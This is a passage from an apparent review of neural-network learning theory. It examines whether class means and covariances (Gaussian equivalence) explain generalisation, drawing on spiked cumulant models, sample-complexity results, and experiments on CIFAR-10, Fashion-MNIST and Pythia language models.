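So far the inputs have had equal variance in every direction. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) allows inputs from a mixture of Gaussians in which each component has a few directions of much larger variance. In the main analysis, all components have mean zero and the same total variance.

They find that the learning rate matters mainly through its product with the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance. If this product grows as d^b, in their scaling of the learning rate, one can replace the activation function after the step with a polynomial plus Gaussian noise. A linear function is enough for b below 1/2, a quadratic below 2/3 and a cubic below 3/4. The required degree grows without bound as b approaches 1. The theorem shows these degrees are sufficient, but a lower degree may also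 work.

Strongly unequal variances in the data can therefore have a similar effect to a larger learning rate. In simulations with the product held at about d^(3/4), the test error was lower when more of the product came from the data and less from the learning rate.

Demir and Doğan also tested the polynomial model on images from a conditional GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST. The tasks were to distinguish T-shirts from trousers and sandals from ankle boots. A polynomial of degree at most five gave nearly the same test error as the original network.

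This is limited evidence about real photographs, because the researchers subtracted each class's mean, rescaled the images and added noise to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Subtracting the means removes an easy cue for a classifier, the difference between the two classes' average images. The experiment also used b = 1, which the polynomial theorem does not cover, so the agreement is an empirical finding.

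### Why Gaussian predictions worked for networks trained on generated images

Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a student network on generated images and found that its errors followed the Gaussian equations. This result is consistent with the failures above because different quantities are Gaussian in the two settings.

Goldt and colleagues study a student with only a few hidden units. They treat only the weighted sums wⱼ·x as Gaussian and apply the actual activation function to each. When the inputs are Gaussian, this treatment stays exact after a large gradient step. The surrogate for a wide network also replaces the outputs σ(wⱼ·x), and this replacement fails when a large step makes the units' nonlinear parts vary together.

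A single hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose the student and the teacher both compute tanh(β*·x). Their weighted sums are Gaussian and identical, so the equations of Goldt and colleagues correctly give an error of zero. Replacing the student's output with 0.606 β*·x plus independent noise gives an error of about 0.05, half from the nonlinear part of the teacher and half from the noise. A network can therefore learn a nonlinear function while the weighted sums entering its hidden units all remain Gaussian.

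Loureiro and colleagues replaced the outputs of trained hidden layers with Gaussian variables and still predicted several learning curves correctly. The linear limit does not apply to their surrogate, because they measured the covariances of the trained features with one another and with the labels or the teacher's features. Those covariances reflect any nonlinear function of the input that the hidden layer has already learned.

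Even so, the formulas of Cui and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with measured covariances is not exact after a large step. The coefficients μ₁(κ) and μ₂(κ) make the spread of the features depend on the input, much as a shared contrast does for pixels, but a single Gaussian retains only the average spread. The size of the resulting error depends on how strongly the coefficients vary with κ. Loureiro and colleagues may have found agreement because the coefficients varied little in their networks.

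## Learning from structure that covariances do not show

A network can also learn from structure missing from its inputs' means and covariances. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2025) isolates this ability with a classification task in which both classes have the same mean and covariance. A surrogate with a separate Gaussian for each class then predicts a 50 per cent error rate, so any network that does better must be using higher-order cumulants.

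### A direction hidden from the covariance

Inputs in one class consist of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. An input in the other class starts as a vector z of the same kind, plus a signal along a fixed direction v of length one:

x̃ = z + √β g v,

where g is +1 or −1 with equal probability and β sets the strength of the signal. At this stage v is easy to find. The variance of v·x̃ is 1 + β, every perpendicular direction has variance one, and v is therefore the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

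The next step, called whitening, divides the component along v by √(1 + β) and leaves the rest of the vector alone. The component along v becomes

s = (√β g + ζ)/√(1 + β),

with ζ a standard Gaussian variable. Its mean is zero and its variance is (β + 1)/(1 + β) = 1. It is also uncorrelated with every perpendicular component, because g and ζ are independent of them. The covariance matrix is now the identity whatever v is, so even someone who knew that matrix exactly would learn nothing about v. This is the spiked cumulant model, and v is the "spike".

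The distribution along v still differs from a Gaussian. With β = 10, the value in the main experiments, s is ±0.95 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. Its histogram has two peaks, and its fourth moment is 1.35 instead of a Gaussian's 3. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry, so the fourth is the lowest-order cumulant that depends on v. A classifier given v could choose the non-Gaussian class whenever |s| lay between 0.60 and 1.50. It would be wrong about 29 per cent of the time, which is the lowest possible error rate for this task.

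### How many examples it takes to find the direction

A learner has to find v from examples. Székely and colleagues first ask how many examples it takes to tell reliably whether a dataset comes from the spiked model or from a standard Gaussian. They let the number of examples grow as d^θ and study the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a dataset is under one model than under the other. A test can be reliable only if the mean square of this ratio grows without bound. For θ below 1 the mean square stays bounded, so no test is reliable, however much computing time it uses.

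Above θ = 1 the mean square does grow, which is necessary for a reliable test but doesn't guarantee one. They therefore tried an exhaustive search over all directions whose coordinates differ only in sign, and its success rate rose steeply near θ = 1. Such a search is practical only in low dimension, because there are about a million of these directions for d = 20 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

Fast algorithms appear to need on the order of d² examples. The evidence comes from tests that compare a low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold. No such polynomial separates the two models with fewer than d² examples, but one of degree four in each example does with more. Extending this limit to all algorithms that run in time polynomial in d relies on the "low-degree conjecture", which is unproved but agrees with known results on many benchmark problems. Without whitening, quadratic polynomials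 would be enough and the number of examples would only need to grow in proportion to d.

Simple training methods can need more than d². Bardone and Goldt analyse a single neuron that learns the classification task by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, with its weight vector w kept at length one. Let α = w·v be the overlap with the hidden direction, which is about 1/√d at the start. The lowest-order term of the average loss that involves α is proportional to α⁴, and so early in training

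dα/dt = cα³

for some constant c. The overlap takes a time of about d/(2c) to reach a fixed size. For a direction that is visible in the covariance, the loss contains α² instead. The overlap then grows exponentially and needs a time proportional only to log d.

The noise in single-example updates limits the size of each step. For the hidden direction, a step can advance t by at most about 1/d², so it takes about d³ examples in total. For the visible direction, the limit is about 1/(d log d), and the total is about d log² d examples.

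Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, study the same kind of data without labels. They focus on independent component analysis, which looks for the least Gaussian projections of a dataset. They prove that FastICA, the most popular algorithm for this, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to find v in its first step from a random start. Stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed loss can find v with on the order of d² examples, but the smoothed loss has to be tuned to the data.

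Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results for an isolated hidden direction are:

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 100 |
| Fast algorithms, conjectured limit | d² | 10,000 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed, tuned loss | d² | 10,000 |
| Single neuron, ordinary gradient descent | d³ | 1 million |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 100 million |

### Trained and random first layers

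Székely and colleagues compared two-layer networks with random features models on this task, both with 5d rectified linear hidden units. The trained networks needed a number of examples proportional to d², which matches the limit for fast algorithms. Even with that many examples, the random features models did no better than guessing. In the trained networks, the weight vectors of some hidden units lined up with v.

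A fixed first layer fails because, with about d² examples, its readout can learn at most the quadratic part of a target. Here that part is zero. The average of xᵢxⱼ is the same in both classes for every pair of coordinates, so every quadratic function of the input is uncorrelated with the label. The useful signal begins at degree four, and in 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million products of four coordinates. Existing results for kernel methods suggest that learning such a function with fixed features takes on the order of d⁴ examples. Those results mostly assume Gaussian inputs, so they can help explain the failure here but do not prove it.

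A random unit's fourth-order response to the hidden direction is proportional to (w·v)⁴, which averages about 0.0003 for d = 100. Once first-layer training has turned w towards v, the unit responds directly to s, and the readout only has to fit a function of one variable.

For comparison, Székely and colleagues also put the signal in the variance, using a Gaussian g and no whitening. Trained networks then needed a number of examples n proportional to d, while random features needed about d². With n proportional to d, a calculation based on Gaussian equivalence correctly predicted that random features would do no better than chance. With n proportional to d², the equivalence failed, although the inputs are Gaussian within each class. The researchers suggest that the spike creates a dominant direction in the features' covariance that also matters for the labels.

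### Help from a visible direction

Networks trained on photographs start using higher-order cumulants much sooner than a d³ or even a d² threshold would suggest. Bardone and Goldt propose that directions visible in the covariance help them do so. In their mixed cumulant model, inputs in the second class also have extra variance along a direction u, perpendicular to v, from an added term √β_u λu, where λ is a standard Gaussian variable. The sign g that controls the hidden direction may depend on λ, and in their simulations it is the sign of λ.

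The average loss then contains a term proportional to the product of the two overlaps α_u and α_v, and the equation for the hidden direction becomes approximately

dα_v/dt = aα_u + 4bα_v³,

with positive constants a and b. The overlap with u grows exponentially, and the new term makes α_v grow along with it. Bardone and Goldt prove that about d log² d examples are enough to begin learning both directions. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,100 examples for d = 100 instead of a million. A weak correlation between λ and g is enough, as long as it doesn't shrink with d. If λ and g are independent, a geometric overlap between u and v does not bring the same speed-up.

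The proof for a single neuron requires α_u and α_v to have the same sign at the start, which happens in half of all runs. This problem did not appear in wide networks. In a simulation with 128 inputs and 512 hidden units, the network began using non-Gaussian information after about 10,000 steps when λ and g were correlated, compared with more than a million when they were not.

Correlating λ with g makes v partly visible in the covariance. With the signal strengths in this simulation (β_u = 5 and β = 10) and perpendicular directions, the leading eigenvector of the covariance has a cosine of about 0.29 with v, compared with about 0.09 for a typical random direction. The network could therefore have been learning about v from second moments alone. To check this, Bardone and Goldt tested the trained network on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Its errors on these inputs and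 on the original data began to differ after about 10,000 steps, so by then it was using more than the covariance. They conclude that the covariance helps some neurons begin to align with v, after which the higher-order cumulants can take effect.

In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) remove v from the covariance altogether. In their main example, the hidden variable g is √2 when |λ| is above 0.67 and −√2 otherwise. Since λ and −λ give the same g, λ and g are uncorrelated, but the average of λ²g is about 1.21. The learner is an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) with a single hidden unit.

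With a rectified linear activation, the autoencoder finds both directions from a number of examples proportional to d. The overlap with u again develops first, and a term proportional to α_u² then pushes the weights towards v. A linear autoencoder finds only u, however many examples it has. The activation function has to suit the kind of dependence. Tanh misses v in this example but can find it when the lowest nonzero average of this kind is that of λ³g, where the rectified linear unit fails. The researchers prove their results on training for the average loss. They derive the finite-sample formulas with the replica method, and simulations with 2,000 inputs agreed with these formulas.

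The linear autoencoder nevertheless reconstructs new inputs more accurately. When Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict the sign of v·x, the linear autoencoder's weights did no better than chance, while the rectified linear autoencoder's did much better. Someone who picked the model with the lower reconstruction error on test data would therefore pick the one that had not learned v.

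The same speed-up occurs in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. For a denoiser with one hidden unit, *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) proves that learning v takes at least on the order of d³ examples when λ and g are independent, but only slightly more than d when they are positively correlated. The proofs assume that the weight vector has a fixed length. Without that constraint, training can shrink the weights to zero, even if the activation function is ideal for the data. In simulations, wider networks could escape this trap.

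### Local filters from non-Gaussian images

Non-Gaussian inputs can change what a network learns even when covariances are enough to solve the task. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, demonstrated this with artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew a Gaussian image z in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their separation, and computed each pixel of the final image as

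xᵢ = erf(Gzᵢ/√2)/Z,

where Z scales the pixels to variance one. A small gain G leaves the image nearly Gaussian. A large one pushes most pixels towards one of two values and produces sharp edges. The network had to distinguish images with a correlation length of 2.8 pixels from images with a correlation length of 5.6.

The network was fully connected, so nothing in its design indicated which pixels were neighbours. With 100 hidden units, it classified more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half of the units developed localised filters, with large weights only in one small patch of the image. Together, the patches covered the whole image, and the filters resembled those of a convolutional network, which has local filters built in. The remaining units learned wave-like patterns that extended across the image.

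For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class with Gaussian images that had the same covariance as the final images x. If they had matched the covariance of z instead, the change in covariance caused by erf might have explained the localised filters. The network was only slightly less accurate on the Gaussian images, but none of its filters were localised.

A translation-invariant covariance matrix explains the waves. Because its entries depend only on the separation between pixels, its eigenvectors are waves that extend over the whole image, and nothing in the matrix favours one location over another. In a simplified model with one neuron, the weights change according to

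dw/dt = (a multiple of the covariance matrix times w) + (a term from the fourth-order cumulant).

With both terms the filter becomes localised. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the cumulant term, the filter became a combination of a few waves.

Gaussian equivalence also failed as the filters localised. In a one-dimensional version with 400 inputs and 8 hidden units, the Gaussian theory predicted the test error correctly until about 40,000 training steps. It then became inaccurate as the filters localised and the hidden units' weighted sums stopped being Gaussian. A sum over a few neighbouring pixels has too few independent terms for the central limit theorem to apply. Goldt and colleagues had proved Gaussian equivalence for images of a similar form, but only for weights that avoid certain directions, and here training moved the weights into directions where it fails.

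The two classes in this experiment have different covariances, so the experiment doesn't show that the network needs higher-order cumulants. Székely and colleagues made these cumulants necessary by training networks to distinguish similar images from Gaussian images with the same covariance. They also varied how much the first-layer weights could change. Networks whose weights could change more needed fewer examples. With 20 inputs, the network whose weights changed least had not learned the task after 20,000 examples.

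Non-Gaussian pixels do not always lead to local filters. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) relates localisation to the pixels' excess kurtosis, which is the fourth moment of a variable scaled to mean zero and variance one, minus 3. In a single-neuron model, filters localise if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, but not if it is sufficiently positive. The lowest possible value is −2, for a pixel that takes two values with equal probability. Ingrosso and Goldt's images approach this value at high gain, so they are especially favourable to localisation.

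Ricci and colleagues found related evidence in real photographs by tracking three deep convolutional networks as they trained on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the first layer's weighted sums was close to zero at the start and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In one network, AlexNet, Gabor filters (small striped patches that respond to edges) formed during the same period. The timing fits the idea that training steered the networks towards non-Gaussian directions, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers also ran FastICA on small patches of ImageNet photographs. It found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² examples, far fewer than the d⁴ it needs on the spiked model. They attribute this to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are.

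### A data model with adjustable skewness and kurtosis

The spiked models fix the type of non-Gaussian structure in advance. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, propose a more flexible model,

x = Wσ(Fz), with σ(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂(t² − 1) + c₃(t³ − 3t) + …,

where z is Gaussian, W and F are matrices, and the polynomials are Hermite polynomials without the normalising factors. The coefficients c₂, c₃ and so on control the departure from a Gaussian. If they are all zero, x is exactly Gaussian.

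Üre and colleagues describe this as independent control of cumulants such as skewness and kurtosis, but they note that each coefficient affects several cumulants. For a single standard Gaussian input with c₁ = 0.5 and c₃ = 0, raising c₂ from 0 to 0.2 increases the variance from 0.25 to 0.33, the skewness from 0 to 1.9 and the excess kurtosis from 0 to 5.1. Changing only the skewness requires solving for several coefficients together. To prove that this is always possible, they count equations and unknowns, but they do not show that the equations have real solutions. A quadratic σ, for instance, cannot produce a skewness above 2.83.

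In their experiments, a two-layer network with 512 hidden units learned to distinguish samples of this model from standard Gaussian vectors. During training, they tested it on the original data and on a version that replaced the non-Gaussian class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The network first used the means and covariances and only later the higher-order cumulants. It then did better on the original data than on the Gaussian version. The results were similar when they fitted the model to T-shirt images from Fashion-MNIST and varied c₃ and c₅.

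In the synthetic experiments both matrices were the identity, so the 128 coordinates were independent and all the non-Gaussian structure lay within single coordinates. The classes also differed in mean and variance, so the network could make progress before it used any higher-order cumulant. The experiments show the order in which a network uses these statistics when several are available, but not how many examples it needs when the classes differ only in skewness or only in kurtosis.

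## Can two moments explain generalisation? The argument and the replies

Many of the failures described so far depend on a particular loss, a shared contrast or a special direction in the data. A more general argument uses only the fact that class means and covariances determine the Gaussian surrogate completely. Keep the network, the training procedure, the number of examples and the share of each class fixed. Then:

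1. If class means and covariances determine the test error, two datasets that share them must give the same error.
2. Trained networks reach different errors on some pairs of datasets that share them.
3. The means and covariances of the inputs therefore cannot by themselves account for how networks generalise.

The argument is valid, and a single example is enough to prove its second step. But an artificial example might have little to do with photographs or text, and a defender of the Gaussian approach can propose a different Gaussian model that the example doesn't rule out.

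### Three random signs

In the earlier example with two random signs, the covariance of the inputs within each class revealed the label. A third sign removes this clue. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁x₂x₃. The inputs with y = +1 are

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1),

all equally likely. Each coordinate is +1 in two of these inputs and −1 in the other two, so its mean is zero. The same is true of the product of any two coordinates, so the covariances are zero as well. Reversing every sign gives the four inputs with y = −1, which have the same means and covariances.

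A Gaussian copy of the data replaces each class with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Here both classes get the same standard Gaussian, so no classifier can do better than chance on the copy. On the original data, multiplying the three signs always gives the right label. There are only eight possible inputs, so even a small network can learn this rule.

The two classes differ in a third-order average, because E[x₁x₂x₃] is +1 in one and −1 in the other. With k signs instead of three, the classes first differ at order k. So for any fixed number of moments, even the first ten, there is a task on which they are useless. The example rules out a universal law, but it leaves open whether two moments are enough for the data people actually use.

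The failure also occurs in high dimension, where the principle is supposed to apply. In the classification task of Székely and colleagues, both classes have the same mean and covariance, but trained two-layer networks still classify better than chance.

### A single neuron and two rectangles

Even a single neuron can violate the principle. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt trained one on inputs from two classes. The first two coordinates of each input are drawn uniformly from one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the rest are standard Gaussian noise. A line parallel to the first axis separates the rectangles perfectly. The neuron applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs and learns by one-pass stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss.

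To find out which statistics guide the weights, they expanded the training equations in powers of the weights. Let m be the difference between the class means, C the covariance within the classes and K the fourth-order cumulant within the classes. The expansion gives

- at lowest order, weights proportional to m;
- at the next order, weights w proportional to C⁻¹m, known as Fisher's linear discriminant;
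- at third order, a correction proportional to −C⁻¹K(w, w, w), where K(w, w, w) is the vector left after summing K against three copies of w.

The second-order terms add nothing new because the rectangles are symmetric. The correction is the first term that would vanish if the classes were Gaussian. Its derivation assumes that the classes are only weakly non-Gaussian, and gives the correction's direction but not its size.

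Suppose one rectangle extends from −2 to 6 along the first axis and from 0 to 2 along the second, and the other is its mirror image through the origin. The class means differ by (4, 2), and a classifier with weights in that direction gets 19 per cent of cases wrong. The variances within each class are 5.33 and 0.33, so the linear discriminant has weights in the ratio 1 to 8, which reduces the error to 1.6 per cent. The correction's components are in the ratio 1 to 32, so adding it turns the weights further towards the second axis, and a classifier with weights (0, 1) makes no errors.

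The linear discriminant is the best possible classifier on the Gaussian copy of these rectangles, with an error of 2.6 per cent. So a neuron that learns the perfect rule for the rectangles has a lower error on them than any classifier can have on the copy.

In the simulations of Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, the weights lined up first with the difference of means and then with the linear discriminant, and the neuron finally reached zero test error. A theory based on Gaussian equivalence predicted the test error correctly throughout training on the Gaussian copy, but only at the beginning of training on the rectangles. The amount of data had a similar effect. With a small fixed dataset, training on the Gaussian copy gave the same error on the rectangles as training on the rectangles.

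This result differs from an older finding about the functions that networks learn. According to *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), training starts with an essentially linear classifier and moves on to more complex ones. The single neuron always has a straight decision boundary, so its function never becomes more complex, but the statistics that determine the boundary's direction change during training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt conjecture that every parametric classifier trained with stochastic gradient descent relies on increasingly higher-order statistics as training goes on, which they call the distributional simplicity bias.

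### Training on copies of CIFAR-10

The expansion is impractical for deep networks, so Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt compared training sets instead. They made copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve its statistics to different degrees, trained the same network on each copy from the same initial weights, and tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

Ideally they would have added one order of cumulants at a time, but this is impossible because no distribution has a nonzero third cumulant and only zero cumulants from some higher order onward. So beyond the Gaussian copy, they used generative models. For the second copy, they trained a separate GAN on each class. Ordinary GANs produced attractive images with the wrong covariances, and sometimes even the wrong means, so they switched to Wasserstein GANs, which matched both much more closely. The third copy was CIFAR-5m.

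The network in the main experiment was a ResNet18. Its accuracy on real test images stayed the same as with ordinary training for a limited number of steps:

| Training images | Source of the images | Steps before accuracy departs from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| GAN copy | One Wasserstein GAN per class | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | One diffusion model, with labels from a trained classifier | About 2,000 |

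Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps cover about an eighth of the 50,000 training images, and 2,000 steps are about five of the 200 passes in a full training run.

Training on the real images gave a final accuracy of about 92 per cent. The researchers who created CIFAR-5m had reported 89 per cent for a ResNet18 trained on it, compared with 95 per cent when trained on the real images. The GAN copy led to a lower final accuracy than CIFAR-5m. Discarding every higher-order cumulant reduces accuracy much more, by up to 65 per cent according to the figure that Bardone and Goldt cite.

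The researchers tested every network on real images, so the experiment does not compare the two errors that the Gaussian equivalence principle equates. A network trained and tested on the Gaussian copy could well have a low error, because ten Gaussians with different covariances in thousands of dimensions may be easy to tell apart. But testing on real images is more relevant to explaining how networks classify new photographs. If class means and covariances were responsible for that ability, networks trained on images with the same means and covariances should have it too.

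The Gaussian copy is also only approximate. The researchers fitted the Gaussians to each colour channel separately and clipped the results to the valid pixel range. If they also drew the channels independently, as this procedure suggests, the copy lacks the covariances between colours. These missing second moments could then explain some of the early departure at 50 steps.

### Other networks, and a result in the opposite direction

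Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found that the departures occurred in the same order in a two-layer network, in the small convolutional network LeNet, in the much deeper DenseNet121 and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

One possible cause is the random initial weights. A sum with many random weights is close to Gaussian, which might make an untrained network insensitive to anything beyond means and covariances. To test this, they repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. This network learned faster but departed from the copies in the same order. Pre-training raised its final accuracy from 85 to 88 per cent. Both figures are lower than the 92 per cent above because this version of the network kept a first layer designed for larger images.

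One result from the two-layer network seems to favour the Gaussian model. After long training, the network classified real images better if it had learned from the Gaussian copy than from the GAN copy. LeNet, which has two convolutional layers, already did better with the GAN copy. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt suggest that accurate means and covariances matter more to a simple fully connected network than the higher-order cumulants that a GAN produces.

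Another possible reason is that the GAN copy has flaws of its own. A classifier with 94 per cent accuracy on real images assigned the intended class to only 80 per cent of the GAN's images, so the copy contains many misleading examples as well as additional higher-order structure. The result is a reason not to assume that each successive copy only adds information. It does not support the view that two moments determine what a network learns, because the two copies have nearly the same class means and covariances but led to different accuracies.

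The CIFAR-100 results were less clear. For the two-layer network and LeNet, training on the Gaussian copy again matched ordinary training at first, but for deeper networks the two diverged very early. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 1,024 pixels in each colour channel, so the covariance estimates are poor. It is unclear whether this explains the early divergence.

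### Testing ordinary networks on altered images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained networks on real images and tested them on synthetic ones at many points during training. If a network relies only on means and covariances, changing those statistics to match another class should change its answer, and removing all higher-order structure should have no effect.

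For the first criterion, they edited images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another class, while changing the pixel values as little as possible. For a single pixel, the edit shifts and stretches the values. If the pixel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1 in the first class, and 0.6 and 0.2 in the second, a value x becomes 0.6 + 2(x − 0.4). The full edit does the same with whole covariance matrices, including the covariances between colours.

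If an edit had no effect, a good CIFAR-10 classifier would still choose the original class, so it would choose the target class less than 10 per cent of the time. Early in training, all the networks chose the target class much more often than that. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the rate peaked at over 40 per cent after 1,024 steps and later fell, often to below 10 per cent.

For the second criterion, Belrose and colleagues drew images from a Gaussian for each class. Accuracy on these images also rose and then fell. On images that preserved only the distribution of each pixel, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level. For some datasets, networks early in training classified these images of independent pixels more accurately than real ones. Network size had little effect on any of these curves.

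These results also support the second step of the argument, but here the training data stay the same. A fully trained network has different errors on two test sets with the same class means and covariances.

Removing the higher-order structure matters more for some datasets than for others. When Belrose and colleagues generated images from the two moments and the allowed range of pixel values, the MNIST digits were clearly recognisable, but the CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like their classes. The late fall in accuracy was correspondingly small for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On photographed house numbers (SVHN), no network ever did better than chance on images that preserved only first-order statistics, perhaps because the digits vary so much in colour, font and background.

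The evidence that networks learn statistics in a strict order beyond the second moment is weak. Belrose and colleagues also tried to generate images with the right third-order statistics, but could not match these and the covariances at the same time, which makes the results hard to interpret. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt could not isolate the third order either. Both studies show that networks first use means and covariances and later use higher-order statistics too, but neither establishes that they use third-order cumulants before fourth-order ones.

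### Low-order statistics of text

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a Gaussian copy of it would make no sense, but tokens do have moments. If each position in a sequence is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token there, the mean of an entry is the probability that a particular token appears at that position. The second moment of two entries from different positions is their average product, which is the probability that two particular tokens appear at those positions. Belrose and colleagues prove in general that moments of order n are the frequencies of combinations of n tokens.

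Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, was tested on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text fell to a low point between training steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. The low point came earlier for single tokens than for pairs. This matches the pattern with images and suggests that the language models first relied on low-order frequencies.

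Later the loss on the artificial text fell again, which did not happen with images. At about the same time, the largest model's loss also began to fall from the start to the end of each sequence, so the model was apparently inferring the statistics of the artificial text from the text itself. A low loss on this text late in training is therefore not evidence that the model relies only on pairs. The test was also incomplete, because the artificial text preserved the frequencies of adjacent pairs but not of pairs of tokens further apart, which are also second moments.

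In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of natural-language data that preserve interactions among tokens up to a chosen order. During training, the prediction error for interactions among few tokens levelled off while the transformers kept learning interactions among larger groups.

### Why low orders might come first

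Belrose and colleagues give an intuition, but not a proof, for why networks learn low-order moments first. They expand the expected loss around the mean input, which gives a sum over the moments of the data, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by the factorial of its order. Because the factorial grows rapidly, the high-order terms should be small before training. Training can later increase the derivatives that multiply useful moments. A related argument expands the network's function around its initial weights, but Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt point out that this expansion breaks down early in the training of networks that learn features.

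Two studies from 2026 found the same order in other settings. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* decomposes images into waves. When the statistics of the inputs are the same at every location, as in image patches, the amplitudes of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only the phases carry higher-order information. Networks learned to use the amplitudes before the phases.

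Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard network for removing noise, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on real test images as on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the real images. Results were similar for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. We would expect the early agreement if the network starts out as an approximately linear function of its input, because the squared error of a linear model depends only on means and covariances.

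*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be low-order. The copies of CIFAR-10 cannot rule this out, because nobody controlled how often each pattern occurs in photographs. The mixed cumulant model of Bardone and Goldt provides a better test, because every input in its non-Gaussian class contains one signal in the covariance and another in the higher-order cumulants. The two signals are equally frequent, but networks still learn the one in the covariance first. Frequency therefore cannot be the whole cause, though it may contribute in images and text.

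### "The Gaussian model is right early in training"

One reply limits the Gaussian model to the beginning of training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt suggest that Gaussian equivalence always applies to the period before higher-order cumulants affect the test error. This fits most of the evidence, although that period was very short for deep networks on CIFAR-100.

But to make this reply is to concede the argument's conclusion. We need to explain how the fully trained ResNet18 generalises, not how it generalises after seeing an eighth of its training images once. The Gaussian copy fails to reproduce the rise in accuracy from that early point to the final 92 per cent.

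The early period of training may still affect later learning. Bardone and Goldt showed that a direction visible in the covariance can help a network find a hidden one from far fewer examples. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt also cite evidence that some defects in the low-level statistics of early training data do damage that later training cannot reverse. Means and covariances can therefore help explain the final error without determining it.

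### "Use more Gaussians"

A second reply is that one Gaussian per class is too crude. The class "dog" contains close-ups and distant views, and light and dark backgrounds. A separate Gaussian for each kind of image might capture what a single one misses.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt tested a version of this idea by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They trained LeNet on the real images, on a mixture of two Gaussians (one per group), and on a mixture of ten (one per original class). The mixture of ten gave better final accuracy than the mixture of two, but both matched training on real images for the same number of steps before real images gave better results. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that the network had by then begun to use higher-order cumulants.

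A mixture with enough components can approximate any dataset, in the extreme case by using one narrow Gaussian per training image. For the three random signs, eight very narrow Gaussians, one at each possible input, reproduce the data almost exactly. Their centres contain the third-order information that the class covariances lacked.

Such a model keeps much more than two moments of the data. A covariance matrix for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries. Three components for one class would have almost as many adjustable numbers as that class's 5,000 training images have pixel values. A mixture is informative when a small number of components, chosen without looking at the test error, correctly predicts that error. The theorems for one Gaussian per class or cluster are useful for this reason, but their success supports a claim about the means and covariances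 of clusters, not classes.

### "Match the learned features instead"

The argument concerns the means and covariances of the inputs. Loureiro and colleagues instead measured the means and covariances of a trained network's last hidden layer, and used them to correctly predict several learning curves for a readout on trained features.

The example of the three random signs shows how this avoids the problem. Suppose training has produced a hidden unit that computes x₁x₂x₃. This feature has covariance 1 with the label, so it equals the label in the Gaussian surrogate, and the surrogate correctly predicts that a readout can be perfect. But that covariance is the average E[y x₁x₂x₃], which involves three inputs as well as the label, so the surrogate now contains the higher-order statistic that the Gaussian copy had discarded.

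The surrogate also takes the feature as given. It explains why a readout does well once the network computes x₁x₂x₃, but not how training found that product among all the functions the network could have computed. For a deep network, much of what needs explaining is how training finds such features. The reply therefore defends the Gaussian model only as a theory of the last layer, and the other layers need a different theory.

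### Prediction and explanation

A defender could also point to the kernel predictions of Karkada and colleagues, who obtained accurate learning curves on real images from pixel covariances. Their formula also applies to the three random signs. The covariances determine the eigenvalue of x₁x₂x₃, and therefore roughly how many examples a kernel needs to learn it. But the formula also requires the label's coefficient on x₁x₂x₃, which is 1 here and has to be estimated from labelled data. If the labels were random, the covariances would be the same but the coefficient would be zero. The formula predicts both cases correctly, but the coefficient determines whether the task can be learned, and it is a higher-order statistic.

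A successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the quantities used to make it explain the result. Generalised cross-validation shows this even more clearly, because it uses the training error as an input and doesn't explain why one network has a lower training error than another. To explain generalisation, a theory has to identify the properties of the data whose removal would make the network fail. The Gaussian copies are useful because they remove every higher-order cumulant while leaving the class means and covariances approximately unchanged.

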